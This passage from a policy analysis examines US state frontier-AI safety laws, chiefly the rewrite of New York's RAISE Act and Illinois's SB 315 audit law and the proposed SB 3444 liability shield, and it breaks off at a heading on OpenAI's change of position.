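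The administration had less success in Minnesota, which banned AI "nudification" tools in May 2026 with only one legislator opposed. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban on these tools, which make sexual images of real people, took effect. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that on 18 August the department filed a statement arguing that the ban went further than federal law, but took no position on whether the judge should block it. The judge denied a preliminary injunction, which does not finally decide whether the ban is constitutional. One of his reasons, quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), was that a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner.

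Neither case involved a frontier-model safety law, and the equal protection argument from Colorado would help little against one. Cooper and colleagues thought the Colorado intervention might encourage companies to bring their own suits against other state AI laws.

The FTC proposed its policy statement in July 2026, about four months late. According to the agency's announcement, the statement treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, answered that the agency cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and also objected on free-speech grounds (EFF, 2026). The group has the better argument, at least on safety laws, because the FTC relies on a general ban on deceptive practices, and a duty to publish a truthful safety framework does not require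 anyone to deceive.

The funding threat has not led to any announced cutoff of funds. Commerce's notice on BEAD eligibility was due in March 2026. In late June, Arielle Roth, who runs NTIA, the Commerce agency in charge of the program, told the House that there was "no final decision" on linking the money to state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September, NTIA opened part of the remaining money, about $21 billion, to new construction projects and left other uses to later guidance, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance at the end of the month, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The delay has kept the money from every state, including those without AI laws.

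California and Illinois were the last two states to have their construction plans approved. A California congresswoman asked Roth whether politics was the reason, and Roth denied it. The delay is unlikely to have been retaliation for frontier AI laws, because New York had signed the RAISE Act and already had its approval, while Illinois had not yet enacted SB 315. When California accepted its $1.4 billion in November, the conditions it disputed were about net neutrality and telephone service.

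The order did not noticeably discourage state legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that Republicans had introduced some of them. Asked about Trump's threat, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, said "we're pretty independent".

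### One national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that AI is a national industry in a race with foreign adversaries. The executive order describes "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on startups, and criticizes some states for regulating beyond their borders. Moreno made the same case in May 2025, saying that "AI doesn't understand state borders".

The argument about startups is weak when applied to the frontier-model laws. California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the three state laws are very similar. No state forbids what another requires, so where the laws differ, a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, it can report incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline and hire the auditor that Illinois requires, though this costs money.

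The complaint that state laws reach beyond state borders is harder to answer. A developer trains one model and releases it across the country, so it cannot easily follow California's law only in California. Voters in Ohio are then affected by rules they had no part in choosing. Even companies that support state laws see the appeal of a single national rule. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said it would have preferred a federal law.

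### State law until Congress acts

Most opponents of the moratorium objected to removing state law before Congress had replaced it, not to national rules themselves. After the vote, Cantwell said that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws" and called for a new federal framework (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Blackburn wanted federal protections for children and privacy to come first. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 for a comprehensive framework on AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

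While state laws stand, a company that dislikes them has a reason to accept a federal statute with real duties in exchange for relief. A moratorium would give the company that relief in advance, and it could then do better by opposing any federal bill. Supporters of preemption can reply that Congress may take years, during which the largest states would set national policy. But a ten-year pause would have done little to hurry Congress. A pause of a year or two would have put more pressure on the industry to accept a federal law, since the state laws would return if none passed.

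Both positions are compatible with a statute that overrides a state duty only where it imposes a federal duty on the same subject. The 2025 moratorium contained no federal safety duties. The 2026 House drafts combined preemption with some federal safety duties, so the debate shifted to whether those duties were strong enough to justify overriding state laws.

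## New York's RAISE Act: a passed bill is rewritten as a condition of signature

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. She signed the text that legislators had passed in June, but only after they agreed to replace almost all of it. The replacement, a chapter amendment that she signed on 27 March 2026, takes most of its wording from California's SB 53. It removes a ban on deploying dangerous models and cuts the maximum fines by 90 percent, but it creates a regulator that California does not have.

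Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill on 5 March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version three weeks later. Bores, who had worked for several years at the data company Palantir, said that AI companies had failed to live up to the spirit of safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

### Edits before the June vote

The introduced bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. The New York State Assembly's March 2025 text required large developers to write and publish a safety framework, called a "safety and security protocol". It also banned them from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing crimes with little human involvement.

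A large developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted report. Another section protected employees who warned the company or the attorney general about a substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company wasn't breaking any law. The protection covered corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

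The bill sent to Hochul contained neither the audits nor the employee protections. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, attributes both losses to the chapter amendment, but the Senate's two amended prints, which BillTrack50's *NY S06953* dates 3 June and 10 June, contradict this. The first print contains both sections. The second, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither, and the Senate passed that text on 12 June by what IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* called a near-unanimous vote. Cooley probably compared the final law with an earlier print, because it also describes the signed law as having a $5 million test for single models, which legislators had already removed from the definition of a large developer.

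The Assembly made its matching amendment in the Codes Committee, according to the bill's heading in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. The prints do not state a reason for the change or show who asked for it.

The 10 June print weakened the bill in other ways. It dropped a company's duty to write a safety framework before training its first frontier model, as well as a clause that let courts hold affiliates liable if a company had structured itself to avoid penalties. Under the earlier prints, harm caused by a human user counted if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". Under the passed bill, the state also had to show that the user's conduct was foreseeable and that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented the harm.

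Legislators had changed the penalties a week earlier. The bill as introduced capped fines at 5 percent of the total computing cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The 3 June print replaced these caps with $10 million and $30 million. The limits are the same for a developer that has spent $200 million on computing. For one that has spent $1 billion, the percentages would have allowed fines of $50 million and $150 million, so the fixed amounts favored the largest companies.

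### Lobbying and campaign money

Bores gave the leading AI companies an early draft in the autumn of 2024 and a second draft that December. He said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that some engaged with the substance, while venture capital groups in California declined to propose edits and later paid for a campaign against the bill.

The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with New York lobbying firms in 2025. Starting in June, it also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Almost $60,000 went to Google ads about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads supplied a form letter to Governor Kathy Hochul. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress,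 asked her to veto the bill.

The sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), says that opponents spent "millions". That figure is plausible if it includes spending by the largest companies. *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like this one. But a company's lobbying total usually covers many bills, so it does not show how much the company spent on changing the RAISE Act.

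Campaign money added to the pressure. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded it, and by December 2025 its network had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterms. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and a group affiliated with the super PAC released its first attack ad against him the same week Hochul proposed her changes. The ad said his bill would "crush innovation", according to Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect.

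Both sides also raised money for Hochul. Dayen reported recent fundraisers by Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, and by Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months. Bores held one that raised $250,000, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. A spokesperson for Hochul told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on government decisions.

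### The governor's redline and the bargain

Hochul sent legislators a redline, a marked-up copy of the bill, on 9 December. It replaced the entire text with that of California's SB 53, making few changes. Most reports, including Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), relied on anonymous sources, but Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) drew on the document itself and also found that it closely mirrored the California law.

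One of Lapowsky's sources described the message to legislators as "take it or leave it", and another saw little difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill. The second source was largely right, because the large developers already had to meet SB 53's requirements in California. Copying those requirements into New York law would mainly have let a second attorney general fine the developers for the same failures.

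On 12 December, parents urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter published by the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2025). Some had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media. The bill dealt with much larger disasters, but the parents saw it as a test of whether the state would set any basic safety rules for AI companies.

Refusing the redline risked a veto that would have left New York with no law, but accepting it would have given up most of what the sponsors had passed. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a republished City & State article, reports that the talks first reached a stalemate and that legislative leaders then negotiated several provisions into the SB 53 text. They won the 72-hour reporting deadline, higher fines for repeat violations, stricter wording for safety frameworks and a new office to oversee the law.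 They did not restore the deployment ban or the test based on computing costs.

Hochul's stated reason was that the June bill was not specific enough. Lapowsky's source had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared her. The timing fits that theory, but the source disliked the redline and offered no direct evidence. Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had sought, since the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to that of California's SB 53. Dayen noted that a Tech:NYC representative had publicly asked for a law closer to SB 53. A trade group could hold both positions, and neither shows who decided to replace the entire text.

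Bores introduced the agreed replacement on 6 January 2026. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, the Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March. The June text, which included a deployment ban, was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it. She signed the replacement, which moved the start date to 1 January 2027, on 27 March, so on paper the ban was in force for eight days.

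### Three texts compared

The final column gives the law as the New York State Assembly (2026) printed it in the chapter amendment.

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost before passage** | | | |
| Annual third-party audit | Yes | No | No |
| Employee protections | Yes | No | No |
| **Lost or reduced in the rewrite** | | | |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
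| Size test for the main duties | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum fines, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | Yes | Not in the act |
| **Kept** | | | |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, with different contents |
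| 72-hour incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, for fewer incidents |
| **Gained in the rewrite** | | | |
| 24-hour warning of imminent danger | No | No | Yes |
| Reports on new models and on internal risks | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership disclosure and fees | No | No | Yes |
| Dedicated office that can write rules | No | No | Yes |

The rewrite also lowered the harm threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, but the final law counts only harm from a single incident.

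### A ban on deployment and a duty to publish

The legislature set the standard in the June bill's ban, and a court would have decided whether a company met it, regardless of what the company had written or believed. Under the final law, each company writes its own standard in a framework. A court can check whether the company published the framework, described it in enough detail and followed it, but not whether the framework was good enough.

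Suppose a company releases a new model even though its tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and that users can easily get around its safeguards. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have sued at once for up to $10 million and asked a judge to order the model's withdrawal, arguing that the release created an unreasonable risk.

Under the final law, the outcome depends on the company's framework. If the company promised there not to release a model that failed such a test, it has broken its own rules and can owe up to $1 million. If it promised only that executives would weigh the results before deciding, the release is lawful, provided the company publishes a truthful summary of the results. The company could also change a strict promise shortly before the release, because it has 30 days to publish the modified framework and its reasons.

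The June bill also set a minimum quality for the framework. It had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk if they worked. Companies also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The final law contains none of these requirements. Its wording is stronger in one place, since it requires a company to "comply with" its framework, whereas the June bill required it only to "implement" one.

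The June bill defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as development and testing, so the ban would have stopped a company from running its business with a dangerous model it kept private. The final law counts only making a model available to someone else as deployment. Like SB 53, it covers internal use through the framework and confidential risk summaries.

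Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit. The June bill did not define an unreasonable risk or list factors for judging one, whereas SB 1047 had listed factors for judging reasonable care. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", though he called this a common issue in law. A company acting in good faith could not be sure in advance that a release was lawful. The state would have had to prove the likelihood of a disaster that had never happened, which is much harder than proving that a company had no framework or ignored the one it had.

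But uncertainty about borderline cases was a reason to define the standard, which legislators could have done by adding a list of factors. Deleting the ban also made the clear cases lawful, including the release of a model that had plainly failed its developer's own tests. Companies whose frameworks promise little gain the most from the deletion. It matters least for a company with a strict framework, because the final law holds that company to roughly the same restriction with a smaller fine.

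### Computing costs or revenue

The June bill applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for their frontier models. The final law instead adopts SB 53's two tiers, which place the main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A company can raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it sells anything. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, which is thought to be training large-scale models without earning revenue. The June bill would have covered the company once it met the spending test, but the final law exempts it from the main duties until its revenue grows.

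Hochul's rewrite also removed a clause on knowledge distillation, a method of training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The clause counted a distilled model as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million to train. Lapowsky reported that it was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, and one of her sources complained that the redline had "let China off the hook". That complaint overstates the clause's effect, because a company would still have had to pass the $100 million spending test. A company that trained only distilled models, at $20 million each, would have had no duties under the bill until its sixth model.

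The final law is broader in one respect. In the June bill, a model (other than a distilled one) counted as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The rewrite dropped the cost requirement. Like the similar test in SB 1047, that requirement would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper.

### The 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines

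The sponsors presented the 72-hour deadline as one of their main gains over California, which allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This second trigger prevents a company from delaying its report by extending an investigation.

But the deadline now applies to far fewer events because the rewrite adopted SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires harm to have already happened. The June bill covered any theft of model weights, serious failure of safety controls or unauthorized use of a model that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

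For example, a company might discover that a software error has disabled its pathogen safeguards for two weeks and that several users obtained dangerous instructions. Under the June bill, it would have had to report this serious failure of its controls within 72 hours. Under the final law, it would have to report the failure only if someone were hurt or the model had deceived the company to get around its controls. A report of this failure after 15 days would help the state prevent an attack more than a report of the attack itself after 72 hours.

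The rewrite's 24-hour rule for imminent danger, taken from SB 53, would not require reporting the disabled safeguards either, because they do not count as a critical safety incident.

### Fines, fees and owners

A large developer that committed four violations would have faced a maximum total penalty of $100 million under the June bill ($10 million + 3 × $30 million) and $4 million under Hochul's redline, which matched California's limit. Under the final law, the maximum is $10 million ($1 million + 3 × $3 million). The sponsors therefore reversed part of the cut to penalties for repeat violations, but none of the cut for a first violation.

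The rewrite also dropped the clause that let the attorney general ask for an injunction. But it preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general may still be able to use them to stop a violation.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it at least every two years. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more, and many will have none. Large developers must also pay a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering the law, but the act does not specify whether that share depends on revenue, computing or something else.

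This section contains the only ban left in the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed its statement and paid its share. The ban does not depend on whether the model is safe, so a company that meets these conditions may release a dangerous one. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company covered. Wiley, another law firm, interprets the act in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) as also allowing the attorney general's larger fines for a missing statement.

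### The office in the Department of Financial Services

The new office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers and already handles their reports of cybersecurity incidents. The office will receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks, collect the fees, and, from 2028, publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the law. New York has thus adopted an office devoted to frontier models and the power to charge developers for it, both of which California removed from SB 1047 in August 2024.

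The New York office's most important power is to adopt regulations to carry out the act. It can also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. California's emergency office has no similar power. If the New York office decided that the state needed to know about stolen weights before anyone was hurt, it could try to require companies to report these thefts. It could also require companies to send it their frameworks, which the act itself gives as an example. Developers might argue in court that a regulation cannot extend the legislature's definition of an incident, but the office would have a good answer in the act's wording on additional reports.

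Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. That description fits the rulemaking better than the enforcement, because the office can impose fines only over disclosure statements and unpaid fees. Enforcing anything else requires a lawsuit by the attorney general. The June bill would have sent incident reports directly to the attorney general, but under the final law the office receives them and only has to consider passing them on.

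The office also cannot restore the provisions that the rewrite removed. Its power to require reports does not let it forbid a release, and it would struggle to use that power to compel audits. The governor appoints the superintendent of financial services, to whom the office answers, so a governor who wants light regulation can have it without changing the law.

### Weaker than the June bill, stronger than California's law

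Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", while the article's headline called the rules "watered down". His claim is relative to other states' laws, and "watered down" is relative to the June bill. The final law is plainly weaker than that bill. It lost the only provision that could have stopped a dangerous release, most of the early warnings and nine-tenths of the maximum fines, and the additions do not make up for these losses.

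The rewritten act is moderately stronger than SB 53. Besides the office and the shorter deadline, it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk. SB 53 requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" each risk, and California deleted a similar requirement for detail when it amended the bill. A company could comply with SB 53 by writing a paragraph of general principles that New York's attorney general might challenge as insufficient.

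The RAISE Act is weaker on whistleblowers than California's SB 53 because it has no section protecting employees who manage catastrophic risks. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law narrows the gap, since it already protects employees and many independent contractors who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. But unlike California, New York does not require large developers to set up an anonymous channel for internal warnings.

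Supporters of Hochul's changes saw the similarity to California's SB 53 as an advantage. Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy", and its president, Julie Samuels, said it would help create a "de facto national standard", according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Shared definitions save companies work and weaken the argument that Congress must override conflicting state laws, but they also carry California's gaps into a second state. Bores said the bargain had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

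How far New York goes beyond California will depend mainly on the office's regulations. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill, listed in Legilist's *S 10456*, that would require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". This would restore part of the June bill's minimum standard, but a regulator would define it in advance instead of a judge deciding after a lawsuit.

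## Illinois in 2026: an audit requirement and a proposed liability shield

California and New York both removed third-party audits from their frontier-model bills in 2025. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, takes most of its duties from those states' laws and adds an annual third-party audit of every large frontier developer. The Illinois legislature was also considering SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes if they published certain safety documents. OpenAI testified in support of both bills.

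### Where the audit came from

Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed two AI safety bills on 3 February 2026. The official summary of one, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), lists third-party audits of large frontier developers. The bill would also have covered chatbot companies with annual revenue of at least $25 million, as Cutinello reported, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, according to Fortune (2026). Her other bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), followed SB 53 more closely and even included a public computing cluster, ILCompute. Its official summary mentions no audit.

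Edly-Allen then moved her proposal into a third bill, SB 315. That bill had started in 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Her first amendment, filed on 11 May, took its title and regulator (the state's emergency management agency) from SB 3312 and its audits from SB 3261. It left out the provisions on chatbots, child-safety liability and the computing cluster.

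The text of that amendment published by the Illinois General Assembly already contains the final law's fines, reporting deadlines and enforcement by the attorney general alone, so none of these was a late concession. Its audit clause required only that audits begin in 2027 and that the auditor be independent and follow "best practices". At a committee hearing on 13 May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, objected that his next-door neighbor could qualify, and he was right, because the clause did not require the auditor to know anything about AI.

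### The amendments of 19 to 21 May

Edly-Allen's second amendment, filed on 19 May, rewrote the audit clause and much else. The table compares the 11 May text with the final law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Provision | 11 May text | Final law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's qualifications | None | Demonstrated competence, including experience with frontier-safety experts | Stronger |
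| Conflicts of interest | No specific rule | No financial ties; pay cannot depend on results | Stronger |
| Account of the audit's methods and staff | None | Required | Stronger |
| Publication of the redacted report | No deadline | Within 30 days, with a summary | Stronger |
| Ownership statements and fees | None | Required from 2027 | Stronger |
| Auditor's access | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | Mixed |
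| First audits | 2027 | 2028 | Weaker |
| Duty to publish and follow a safety framework | No delayed start | 2028 | Weaker |
| Main finding | Any noncompliance the auditor identifies | Whether the company "substantially complied", and any material deviations | Weaker |
| State's copy of the report | Redacted only where federal law requires | Company may also redact trade secrets and security details | Weaker |
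| Private suits under the act | Not mentioned | Ruled out | Weaker |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Not mentioned | Ruled out | Weaker |

The new qualifications exclude Curran's neighbor. The conflict rules would also exclude a testing firm in which the developer had invested. The auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, so readers may be able to tell whether it examined thousands of test records or a few slides, unless the company redacts that part.

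The change to the main finding gives companies more leeway. Suppose a developer promised to run 20 tests before releasing a model and ran 18. Under the 11 May text, an auditor who noticed the gap had to report it. Under the final law, the auditor can find substantial compliance and omit the two missing tests if it considers them immaterial. This keeps trivial lapses out of the report, but the auditor who decides what is immaterial works for the company under review.

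The redactions to the state's copy are harder to justify. A company can now withhold trade secrets and security details from the attorney general as well as from the public. If an auditor found that a developer had skipped a test of whether its model would help with pathogens, the attorney general might receive a report with the details of that test blacked out. The company has to explain each redaction and keep the full text, which the state could demand in a lawsuit, but the state would first need grounds to sue. The same amendment exempted unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, so the state could have read them in full without having to release them to competitors, which leaves the risk of a leak as the remaining reason for redaction.

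The delay matters less for safety frameworks than for audits. California already requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks, but no other state requires audits, so the delay means another year without an audit requirement. Both duties begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that month would have almost no record of compliance with Illinois law to examine.

A Capitol News Illinois report published by CNHI described the amendments as clarifying "that no civil liability is created". The amended text is narrower than that. It rules out a private right of action but, like SB 53, leaves ordinary negligence claims intact. The 11 May text let only the attorney general seek the act's fines but did not specify whether anyone else could sue, so a court might conceivably have allowed such suits.

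The second amendment also made frontier-model regulation an exclusive power of the state, which stops Chicago, for example, from adopting a stricter ordinance. A further sentence would have barred local rules on disclosing the use of AI in commercial communications with consumers, but the third amendment, in the Illinois General Assembly's print of 20 May, deleted it. Cities therefore kept some power over AI in advertising and customer service, though not over frontier models.

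Edly-Allen filed the fourth amendment on 21 May, the day the Senate voted. It removed two sentences about modified models from the definition of a frontier developer, according to the Illinois General Assembly. One excluded a person who originally trained a model "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version". That sentence was probably meant to spare the original developer responsibility for other people's changes. Without the deletion, however, a company that published its weights could have argued that it stopped being a frontier developer, and lost all its duties, as soon as a stranger fine-tuned a copy.

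It also left unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model is itself a frontier developer. The law counts the computing used in the original training as well as in later modifications, so a startup that lightly adapts a large open model might qualify. As under SB 53, a startup below the revenue threshold would have only the lighter duties, which carry no fine under the main penalty clause.

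CNHI reports that the week's amendments drew on recommendations and requests from the emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. California never gave such a list for SB 53, but CNHI does not link any of the four to a specific clause. Republicans probably wanted the auditor qualifications, given Curran's complaint. It is unknown who wanted the state's copy redacted.

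Because the bill was rewritten quickly, the final law contains at least one mistake. The law exempts from public-records requests any employee report "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower protections are in Section 20, and Section 30 doesn't concern employees. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but an employee deciding whether to report a danger might not want to rely on that.

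### Votes, deadlines and fines

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it unanimously in the last week of May. All five opponents were Republicans, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The provisions on frameworks and audits take effect on 1 January 2028, and the rest, including incident reports and whistleblower protections, take effect a year earlier. The newspaper gives the 2028 date for the whole law.

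Like New York, Illinois sets deadlines of 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and 24 hours to warn of imminent danger. It also copied the definition of an incident from California's SB 53, including its gap for stolen weights.

The maximum fines also match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer that hired no auditor for three years could owe up to $7 million for that failure ($1 million + 2 × $3 million). It could not easily hide this, because the law requires it to publish each year's report. Breaking a promise in the framework carries the same fines, but outsiders would find that much harder to notice without an audit.

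The ownership statements, the fees and the $1,000-a-day penalty also come from New York's law, but in Illinois companies must renew the statements every year instead of every two years.

### What a compliance audit can show

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that covers frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of internal risks, and truthful statements. Most of the substance is in the framework, which the company writes itself, so an audit can establish whether the company did what it promised. This is useful because outsiders could not otherwise find out.

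Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and not to release any that scores above 60 percent. An auditor can compare the test date with the release date, read the score and check who approved the launch. If the company released the model on 3 March and tested it on 20 March, the auditor should catch the violation. The attorney general could then seek a fine without waiting for an employee to report it.

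The same audit would not show that 60 percent is a safe limit or that the test measures the right skills. The law gives auditors access to materials but does not mention access to the models, so they need not run any tests of their own. They also work after the fact, so a company that broke its promise in February might not hear from its auditor until December, when millions of people had been using the model for most of a year.

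If a company commits in its framework only to having executives consider test results before each release, it could pass the audit by producing records of a ten-minute meeting, even if the results were alarming. The law comes closest to checking the company's judgment by requiring an assessment of its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. An auditor could use this assessment to point out that the head of safety has no power to delay a launch, but the law does not require the company to change that.

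Companies with vague frameworks do better in an audit than those with specific ones, because each detailed promise gives the auditor another possible violation to find. Over time, this could lead companies to write less. The audit clause that California considered in July 2025 partly guarded against this by requiring auditors to identify any part of a framework too unclear to assess. Illinois did not include that check. New York's requirement to describe safety practices "in detail" may help, however, since a company is likely to use one framework in every state.

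Companies also choose and pay their own auditors. They cannot tie payment to the result, but they can hire someone else the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. Illinois has no penalty for auditors who break its rules, whereas the California clause would have fined auditors who broke the rules it set. Illinois also does not require auditors to be licensed. The later House proposals in Congress would introduce a license for outside evaluators.

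Security rules could make a careful audit difficult. A developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. It has good reason to do so, because the material could include instructions for defeating its safeguards. But an auditor who must compare hundreds of test records largely from memory will miss things. Confidentiality terms may also keep the auditor from warning anyone about a danger that falls outside the report because the developer hasn't broken a promise. The whistleblower section protects only employees.

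At a hearing on 20 May, Ninia Linero, representing the technology trade group TechNet, raised the related problem that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial accounting, where professional bodies have written detailed rules. Frontier-model safety has no comparable rules. The objection has most force when auditors must judge whether a developer kept a broad promise, such as one to apply appropriate safeguards, and little when they are checking whether a test took place before a release date.

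### SB 3444 and its liability shield

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, the day after Edly-Allen filed her bills. According to the summary printed with the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by a frontier model if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website.

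A developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a US federal agency. According to BillTrack50, the whole act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, which would end the shield too.

The breadth of SB 3444's liability shield depended mostly on the word "recklessly." A company can be negligent without noticing a danger, but recklessness generally means that it knew of a serious risk and ignored it, which is much harder to prove. The bill would have removed liability for negligence that fell short of recklessness, a category that includes most industrial accidents.

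Suppose a developer relies on an outdated test that any careful rival would have replaced. The test misses a dangerous ability, someone uses the model in an attack, and 200 people die. If a court valued each death at $5 million, the families could recover $1 billion under negligence law. Under SB 3444, they would recover nothing unless they proved that the developer had known the test was inadequate. If such a disaster had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the shield would remove an expected liability of $1 million a year (0.001 × $1 billion), and with it the developer's financial reason to spend up to that amount on a better test.

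In exchange for giving up its residents' claims, Illinois would have received two published documents. Large developers already had to publish similar ones under SB 53, so the state would have gained very little. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Experts told Fortune that it took a very weak approach to corporate liability and was unlikely to pass.

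Granting liability protection in return for safety duties can be reasonable. The right to sue is worth less if a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, and a company facing unlimited claims may resist any duty that creates evidence against it. A legislature could protect companies that meet demanding standards and prove it to an independent auditor. The public would then give up compensation it might never have collected in exchange for better prevention. SB 3444's conditions were too weak for this because, according to its summary, the bill required a developer to publish a protocol but set no standard for its quality.

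SB 315, by contrast, gives developers no protection from liability for the same kind of document, and its duties add to those under other laws. A developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Victims in a negligence suit could ask a court to order the report's release, and a finding that the developer had skipped its own test would help them considerably.

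### OpenAI's change of position

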